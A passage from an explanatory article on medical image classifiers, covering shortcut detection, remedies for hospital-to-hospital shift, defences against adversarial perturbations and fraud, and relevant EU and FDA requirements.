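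The subtraction is also only a rough rule, even when its assumptions hold. Suppose that shuffling removes the disease sign in the two-cue model and leaves the site mark. The internal AUC is 0.945 and the shuffled AUC is 0.90, so the estimate is 0.545, but the real AUC at a hospital where the mark is uninformative is 0.625. This error may be one reason why the method tends to underestimate external results.

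### Why a plausible heat map is not enough

Developers often check a classifier with heat maps, such as saliency maps, which show what parts of an image the network relied on but not what it detected there. A map that highlights the lungs might look the same whether the network was responding to a patch of pneumonia, a chest drain or the contrast of a particular machine. DeGrave and colleagues' maps highlighted the lungs in some X-rays and the corner markers in others, so someone could choose examples to suggest that the network relied on either one.

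Some cues are also impossible for people to recognise. Networks can identify a patient's sex from a brain scan, but doctors generally can't reliably. A doctor looking at a heat map therefore couldn't tell whether the highlighted region shows signs of dementia or of the patient's sex.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, introduced a method called OSCAR that compares heat maps from three networks over a whole test set. One is the classifier under test. Another predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex, and the third detects the disease but learned from data in which the attribute and the disease were roughly unrelated. The comparison works as follows:

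1. Make a heat map for every test image with each network.
2. Divide the images into regions and rank the regions by their average importance in each map.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all images, which gives one ranking per network.
4. Use the balanced network's ranking to predict the other two with a straight line, and correlate what the line leaves unexplained.

A high correlation in the last step means that where the tested classifier differs from the balanced one, it tends to give more weight to the regions that reveal the attribute.

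Achara and colleagues trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 CheXpert X-rays. All but 25 of the patients with fluid were women, and all but 25 of those without it were men. The correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for ResNet-50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for Inception-v3, depending on how they divided the images. As they added exceptions to the training data, the correlation fell towards zero and accuracy rose for the patient group with the lowest accuracy.

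They also tested how well a simple classifier could identify sex from the ResNet-50's internal features. Its AUC was 0.924 for the skewed network and 0.909 for the balanced one. The AUCs were close even though the skewed network was much less accurate for the worst-served group. As with traces of the hospital, a network can encode an attribute without relying on it.

OSCAR gives a developer a number to test, rather than a picture to interpret, but it still depends on heat maps. Someone must also name the attribute in advance and have enough data to train the balanced network. The images must be aligned so that the same region shows the same part of the body, which is easier for chest X-rays than for skin photographs. Even then, a high correlation shows only that the two networks rely on the same regions, and they could be using different patterns there.

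### What these checks can miss

G-AUDIT and OSCAR can only test attributes that someone has recorded. A collection might list the patient's age and the year, but not the symbol an attacker has planted or the technician who took the X-ray. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always correspond to recorded attributes, and proposes a way to find groups without them. Masking, shuffling and clustering don't need recorded attributes either, but a person still has to work out which cue caused a suspicious result.

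Masking can't isolate cues such as contrast and sharpness, which overlap the signs of disease. Shuffling preserves differences in contrast but largely destroys differences in sharpness, which depend on neighbouring pixels. If a network used sharpness, Ong Ly and colleagues' method would then count sharpness as a real sign of disease and overestimate the external AUC. Zhang and colleagues' detectives could reveal that such a cue was available.

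As DeGrave and colleagues warned, a shortcut that works at every test hospital also raises the external AUC, so even an accurate prediction of that AUC would not reveal the shortcut. A subgroup test can expose it if someone thinks to separate patients by the right cue, such as a chest drain.

None of these checks searches for the small change to an image that would do the most damage, so a classifier could pass all of them and still fail under PGD. Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks can succeed without any spurious correlate. A classifier that fails a check is also not necessarily easy to attack with small perturbations, since the networks trained on tinted images were harder to attack.

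Developers therefore need a separate evaluation that starts from a threat model and uses several strong attacks on the finished classifier, run by an evaluator who has access to its weights. An audit can still help them plan it. If the audit finds that a classifier responds to ink or rulers, the evaluator should test images where someone has added them on purpose, as well as images with small computed perturbations.

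## Which remedies work against shift, and which against attack?

A developer who has found a shortcut can change the training data or the training method so that the cue no longer helps to predict the label. This may protect the classifier both at a new hospital and against someone who adds the cue on purpose. Small computed perturbations need a different remedy, because they can exploit any feature the classifier uses, including genuine signs of disease. That remedy has to keep the classifier's answer the same throughout a small region around each image.

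### Breaking the link between cue and label

The simplest remedy is to balance the training data so that the disease is equally common at every hospital, on every scanner or in every group of patients. When Zech and colleagues did this, the internal and external AUCs were nearly equal. In the two-cue model, the site mark matches the label in 90% of the training images. If the developer counts each mismatched image nine times, the mark matches the label only half the time in the weighted data, its weight falls to ln 1 = 0, and the classifier uses only the disease sign. Accuracy at the training hospital drops from 90% to 75%, but it is also 75% everywhere else, even if an attacker sets the mark.

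Balancing requires the cue to be recorded for every image, and at least a few images of every combination of cue and label. The early COVID-19 collections that took each class from a separate source could not meet the second condition.

Balancing by copying images also enlarges the training set more when there are several cues. In the brain scans that Fay and colleagues used, the patient's sex and the source study each matched the age group in 90% of the training images. If these matches were independent, 81% of the images matched on both cues and 1% on neither. Copying images until all four combinations are equally common would then multiply the size of the training set by 4 × 0.81 = 3.24. Fay and colleagues report an increase of 224.3%, which fits this calculation. The rarest combination would consist of about 29 different images, each repeated 81 times, so a network could easily memorise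 them.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, divides the training images into groups and minimises the average loss on the worst-performing group. If the groups are the four combinations of mark and label in the two-cue model, a classifier that follows the mark gets every image right in two groups and every image wrong in the other two. One that follows the disease sign gets 75% right in all four, so GroupDRO favours it. This result depends on the choice of groups. If each group is a whole hospital and the mark matches the label in 90% of images at every hospital, following the mark is 90% accurate in every group, and GroupDRO does not discourage it.

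For invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, a developer needs to know only which hospital each image came from. IRM adds a penalty to the ordinary loss. In the version that Vo, Zare and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Invariant Learning for Out-of-Domain Generalization on Multi-Site Mammogram Datasets*, tested, training minimises

Σ over hospitals e of [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

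Here Φ is the classifier's score, Rᵉ is the average loss at hospital e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero if making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss at that hospital.

Suppose the mark matches the label in 90% of images at one hospital and 70% at another of the same size. The best weight for the mark is 2.20 at the first hospital and 0.85 at the second, while the best weight for the disease sign is 1.10 at both. Ordinary training on the pooled images gives the mark a weight of 1.39. The scores are then underconfident at the first hospital and overconfident at the second, so both slopes differ from zero. A classifier that uses only the disease sign avoids the penalty. But if the mark matched the label in 90% of images at both hospitals, a classifier could use it without penalty. A related method, variance risk extrapolation (VREx),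 penalises differences in average loss between hospitals and has the same limitation.

Last-layer retraining changes only the weights that combine a trained network's internal features into a score. The developer needs a smaller set of images in which the cue and the disease are unrelated. Jabbour and colleagues also retrained only the last layer, using features learned from a related disease. This approach can't help much if the frozen layers barely represent the disease, which simplicity bias can cause.

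Feature disentanglement divides the network's internal features into one part for the disease, z₁, and one for the cue, z₂. Training then minimises

classification loss + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. The developer has to name the cue in advance and label it in every image.

### Balancing compared with disentanglement

Müller and Berens compared these approaches in a February 2026 benchmark. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on CheXpert X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue. Another was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans. The cue there was an artificial filter that weakened a narrow band of fine detail. Each cue matched the label in 95% of the training images. The last column of the table shows how accurately a simple classifier could recover the patient's sex from the features meant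 for diagnosis (chance is 50%).

| Training method | X-ray AUC, no correlation | X-ray AUC, reversed | Retina AUC, no correlation | Retina AUC, reversed | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Balancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Second network that tries to predict the cue | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 76% |
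| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 82% |

On the X-rays, balancing alone did about as well as the best of the more complicated methods, although it left much more information about sex in the features. On the retinal scans, distance correlation with balancing did best, but the results for balancing alone varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09 on the reversed images.

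Maximum mean discrepancy probably did badly because it measures how much the distributions of z₁ and z₂ differ, not whether z₁ and z₂ are independent. Two identical sets of features would have a discrepancy of zero even though they depend on each other completely.

Fay and colleagues also found that balancing worked about as well as their own disentanglement method, MIMM-X, or better. On brain scans with the correlations reversed, accuracy was 27.2% with ordinary training, 81.9% with balancing and 82.8% with MIMM-X. On scans without any correlation, it was 87.3% with balancing and 82.6% with MIMM-X. In detecting fluid around the lungs, the two methods were within 0.1 percentage points of each other on both kinds of test. MIMM-X avoids the larger training set that balancing requires, but it needs careful tuning. Without the two components that balance its competing objectives, its accuracy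 on the reversed brain scans fell to 54.0%.

These experiments changed only one or two known correlations within existing collections, so they do not show what happens at another hospital. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-ray Classification under Distribution Shift* tests five methods at five external hospitals. The shortcuts were demographic attributes, and the methods were meant to reduce differences in performance between groups of patients. They could close these gaps on data like the training data, but the improvement often disappeared at the other hospitals. Closing the gaps also involved trade-offs with other measures of performance, and the paper questions whether removing such shortcuts is always beneficial.

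### Do invariance methods beat ordinary training?

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a set of tests that compares training methods under the same conditions. Each method trains on images from several sources, called domains, and is then tested on images from a domain it has not seen. The image collections include PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs.

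The table gives average accuracy on the unseen domains. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints the results for models chosen using only images from the training domains. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also gives results for models chosen using images from the test domain. The CORAL method makes the averages and correlations of internal features similar across domains.

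| Training method | PACS, chosen on training domains | PACS, chosen on test domain | VLCS, chosen on training domains | VLCS, chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 77.6% |
| IRM | 83.5% | 84.5% | 78.5% | 76.9% |
| GroupDRO | 84.4% | 87.1% | 76.7% | 77.4% |
| VREx | 84.9% | 87.2% | 78.3% | 78.1% |
| CORAL | 86.2% | 87.1% | 78.8% | 77.7% |

The differences are small. When researchers chose models using the training domains, only CORAL beat ordinary training on both collections, by 0.7 and 1.3 percentage points. On PACS, GroupDRO and VREx beat ordinary training only when researchers chose the model using the test domain. A hospital that buys a classifier usually can't give the developer labelled images for choosing the model, so the other columns are more realistic.

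Researchers still use DomainBed's protocol. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) ran it 540 times with five training methods to study how to choose among the versions of a network saved during training. However, PACS mainly tests a change of style, so it is a poor test of methods designed for a cue whose link to the label varies between sites.

Vo and colleagues trained networks to detect cancer in mammograms. They used five collections from the United States, Portugal and Cyprus for training, treated each collection as a separate site, and tested the networks on collections from Egypt and Sweden. They included two versions of ordinary training, one fully tuned and one that used the IRM program with the penalty set to zero.

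| Training method | ResNet34, Egypt | ResNet34, Sweden | ConvNeXt, Egypt | ConvNeXt, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, fully tuned | 0.740 | 0.664 | 0.832 | 0.727 |
| Ordinary, IRM program without penalty | 0.652 | 0.549 | 0.798 | 0.669 |
| IRM | 0.436 | 0.495 | 0.709 | 0.580 |
| VREx | 0.672 | 0.628 | 0.785 | 0.596 |

Fully tuned ordinary training had the highest AUC in every column. The ResNet34 trained with IRM also did worse than chance on images from its own training collections (0.460 and 0.391), so it had failed to learn the task. That is evidence that IRM is hard to optimise, but it is little evidence about whether an invariant classifier would transfer better. VREx compared more favourably with the second version of ordinary training, scoring higher with ResNet34 and lower with ConvNeXt.

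Other studies have had more success. *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that both IRM and VREx improved significantly on ordinary training on a benchmark for eye disease. *Domain Adversarial RetinaNet as a Reference Algorithm for the MItosis DOmain Generalization* (2021) describes a network that detects dividing cells on microscope slides. A second network was trained to identify the scanner from the detector's features, and training the detector against it improved detection on unfamiliar scanners. The detector served as the reference in a public competition, where only four of the 17 entries beat it.

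*AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a newer evaluation from the *Journal of Imaging Informatics in Medicine*. The evaluation compared six methods with ordinary training on prostate MRI scans and mammograms, each time leaving one domain out of the training data. The best method for grading prostate cancer was Fish, which favours weight changes that reduce the loss in several domains at once. Its average AUC on unseen domains was 0.678, compared with 0.613 for ordinary training, a statistically significant difference. The methods also improved breast density classification.

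How well researchers tune ordinary training may explain part of this disagreement. In the mammogram experiment, tuning alone raised the external AUC by 0.03 to 0.12, and the gain from Fish was 0.065. Replacing ResNet34 with ConvNeXt, a newer design, also helped ordinary training more than either penalty did. An AUC of 0.678 is still too low for a classifier to grade cancers on its own, so a hospital would have to test such a system locally whichever method its developer used.

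### Making the images more alike

Image harmonisation changes the images instead of the training method. One common technique, histogram matching, gives every image the same distribution of brightness as a reference image:

1. For each brightness level in the new image, work out what share of the pixels are darker.
2. Find the level in the reference image with the same share of darker pixels.
3. Replace the first level with the second.

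If a new machine makes every pixel 25 levels brighter, histogram matching removes the difference completely, without identifying the machine. Matching would also leave very little for Ong Ly and colleagues' shuffled-pixel networks to use. But it can't remove a corner marker or a difference in posture, and it can erase signs of disease. Fluid, for example, makes the lungs brighter on an X-ray, and matching would cancel part of that brightness.

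*BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) introduces a version for mammograms that matches only the breast and ignores the black background, whose size varies between images. It reports that this reduced the effects of shift on two outside collections and significantly outperformed two methods that vary or mix image styles during training. The task was to classify breast density, which depends largely on how bright the tissue looks, so matching could have erased the relevant sign, but this risk was apparently manageable.

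Stain normalisation does the same for the colours of a microscope slide. The alternative is augmentation, which randomly varies the colours, brightness or sharpness of the training images so that the network learns to ignore such differences, but the developer has to guess which differences a new laboratory will introduce. According to *Impact of rescanning and normalization on convolutional neural network performance in multi-center*, a study of prostate slides, augmentation can partly compensate for stain variation but most likely not fully. Augmentation against one kind of change can also make the network worse at handling another. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, training with noise greatly reduced accuracy on low-contrast images.

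If the same tissue has been imaged on several scanners, developers can correct a foundation model's embeddings directly. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) adds a small stage to five models and trains it with a contrastive loss, which brings matching embeddings closer together and pushes others apart. The embeddings then varied less between scanners, and classifiers built on them predicted changes in the EGFR gene better for all five models. One model, UNI, benefited substantially even though it had seemed unaffected by the scanner in a two-dimensional plot of its embeddings, so such a plot is not a reliable check.

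Cropping can help too, since it removes every cue outside the region of interest. *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift* (2026) reports that the average AUC fell from 0.801 on internal tests to 0.719 on other datasets. Giving the networks only the region of interest improved the external results, especially for a vision transformer, whose AUC rose from 0.666 to 0.805. But a person or another program has to find that region first, and mistakes at that step could introduce new errors.

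### Training against an attacker

None of the studies of balancing, invariance or harmonisation described here attacked its networks with small perturbations. We have little reason to expect these methods to stop such attacks, because an attacker can exploit genuine signs of disease too.

Adversarial training addresses such attacks directly. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, give its objective as

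min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss, and the developer chooses θ to minimise it. In practice, a computer alternates between the two. It runs PGD on a batch of images, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, and then starts again with the next batch. If PGD takes ten steps, each adjustment requires about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

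Dong and colleagues write that adversarial training generally preserves performance on unaltered images, but it has reduced accuracy on photographs. On CIFAR-10, it made Ilyas and colleagues' network far more robust but lowered its ordinary accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. Moayeri and colleagues' most strongly trained ResNet-50 lost almost 20 points on ImageNet, and their study found that such training can also increase reliance on spurious cues. In medical imaging, adversarial training helped some of the five skin-cancer networks more than others.

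The limit ε is harder to choose for medical images than for photographs. If a perturbation within the limit can erase the faint line at the edge of a small pneumothorax, adversarial training will include images that lack the line but are still labelled "pneumothorax". The network can fit those images only by using some other feature, such as a chest drain. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens, but a developer could ask a radiologist to read the most strongly altered training images before choosing ε.

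#### Filters and detectors

A filter is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Dong and colleagues warn that this is riskier for medical images, because the diagnosis often depends on only a few pixels. A filter that smooths away small irregularities could also erase a small lesion.

A detector leaves the image alone and tries to recognise that someone has altered it. Training minimises the average of

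L(g(x + δ), 1) + β · L(g(x), 0)

where g is the detector's output, 1 means altered, 0 means genuine, and β sets how much false alarms count. The perturbations in this formula usually come from attacks on the classifier alone, as in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Evaluators must also test a detector against an attacker who knows of it, because that attacker can search for a perturbation that fools the classifier and the detector together.

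#### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer for a given image. It therefore holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet. One way to obtain such a proof for a large network is randomised smoothing:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, and classify every noisy copy.
2. Return the most common answer.
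3. If the probability p of that answer is above one half, no perturbation with an L2 length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change it.

This reuses the half-space formula from Ford and colleagues' argument. A perturbation of length r reduces the probability of the answer most when the boundary is flat. In that case the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is above one half as long as r is smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

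The guarantees are often small. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the proof covers perturbations up to a length of 0.23. On a grey X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every pixel by a single brightness level gives a length of 0.88. Covering that change at the same p would require noise with a standard deviation of 0.38, which is more than a third of the range from black to white and would hide most signs of disease. The software also has to estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.993, which limits the guarantee to about 2.5σ.

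A certified answer can also be wrong. The proof covers only changes within the limit, and ink and most changes of scanner exceed it. A classifier that relied on a large, conspicuous marker might even have strong guarantees, because small perturbations could not hide the marker.

### Protecting the image and checking the answer

Hospitals and insurers can also make images harder to alter and wrong answers easier to notice. One way is to fix the settings, lighting and positions that staff use to capture images. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) provides a way to measure the variation that remains under such rules. Its images show the same artificial body on 13 CT scanners, with a common protocol and, for the main tests, a fixed radiation dose, so differences between them come from the scanners and from noise. The paper recommends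 testing a classifier on a scanner that supplied none of its training images. It also notes that scanners from the same manufacturer are similar, so a new scanner is a fairly easy test if the training images came from others by that manufacturer.

Controlled capture can also hinder fraud. If the camera sends its first acceptable photograph straight to the insurer, a doctor can't take several and submit the most profitable one. But the doctor can still draw on the skin beforehand, and someone with access to the file can perturb it afterwards.

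A digital signature can block attacks that alter the image file after capture. The camera or scanner computes a short code from all the pixel values and encrypts it with a secret key. The software that runs the classifier checks the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed by one level. The signature doesn't protect against ink, a sticker on the lens or a stolen key. Ordinary processing such as compression also breaks it, so the hospital must check the original file and then process it on a system it trusts. Signing training images would also make poisoning harder, but a contributor could still attach wrong labels to genuine images.

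Human review works best against changes that people can see and have reason to question. A reader would notice a conspicuous computed patch, probably accept ink as normal, and miss a small perturbation. A reader who misses the change might still notice that the classifier's answer doesn't fit the image. Suppose an insurer has an independent specialist re-read a random 2% of images, and a dermatologist submits 200 altered ones. The chance that the specialist receives at least one of them is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. But a disagreement about one borderline mole would prove nothing, so the insurer would have to look for a pattern of disagreements involving the same doctor.

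Monitoring after deployment is better at detecting shift than attacks. Confirmed diagnoses arrive late or never, but a hospital can track the images and scores from each machine and investigate a sudden change. If 3% of 1,000 monthly images are normally positive, the count averages 30 and varies by about five by chance. A new scanner that doubled the count would be obvious, but five altered images a month would not stand out from the chance variation unless the hospital kept separate counts for each doctor.

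When monitoring reveals a change, staff may be able to correct the scores without retraining the network. Temperature scaling divides the scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities, which makes the classifier less confident without changing the order of the cases. In *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift*, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on external data from 0.180 to 0.150. The remaining gap is large, and because temperature scaling leaves the order of the cases unchanged, it can't restore an AUC that has fallen.

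### What regulators ask for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It also calls for measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples where appropriate. The duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices were postponed in 2026 and apply from 2 August 2028.

In its guidance on device cybersecurity, the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers for a threat model and security test results. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software also covers data poisoning, inputs altered to mislead a model, and loss of performance after deployment. Neither document sets a minimum robust accuracy, so manufacturers have to justify their own choice of attacks and limits.

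### Remedies against three kinds of failure

No study described here tested the same network against all three of new acquisition conditions, inserted cues and computed perturbations, so some entries in this table are inferences from how the remedy works.

| Remedy | New acquisition conditions | Inserted cues | Computed perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing, GroupDRO | Help if the harmful cue is recorded | Help against recorded cues | No reliable protection |
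| IRM, VREx | Mixed results | May help if the cue's link to the label varies between training sites | No reliable protection |
| Disentanglement | Helps with a named cue, uncertain at new hospitals | Helps against a named cue | No reliable protection |
| Last-layer retraining | Helps if the frozen features represent the disease | Partial help against known cues | No reliable protection |
| Harmonisation, stain normalisation | Help with brightness, contrast or colour | Little help | No reliable protection |
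| Augmentation | Helps with the changes it imitates | Helps if the cue is added to images of both classes | Noise gives moderate protection |
| Adversarial training | Better with noise and blur, worse with low contrast | Little help, may increase reliance on the cue | Substantial protection within the chosen limit |
| Detectors | May flag unfamiliar images | Doubtful if genuine images contain the cue | Uncertain until tested against an informed attacker |
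| Certified bounds | No help beyond the certified size | No help with large cues | Proof for small perturbations |
| Controlled capture | Reduces differences between sites | Prevents some cues, but not ink applied beforehand | Leaves the file open to changes |
| Signed files | No help | Stop edits to the file, but not ink on the skin | Stop changes after signing, but not stickers on the lens |
| Human review | Catches some errors | Catches cues that look out of place | Catches some wrong answers, but rarely the perturbation |
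| Monitoring | Detects large changes | Detects frequent use | Detects frequent use |
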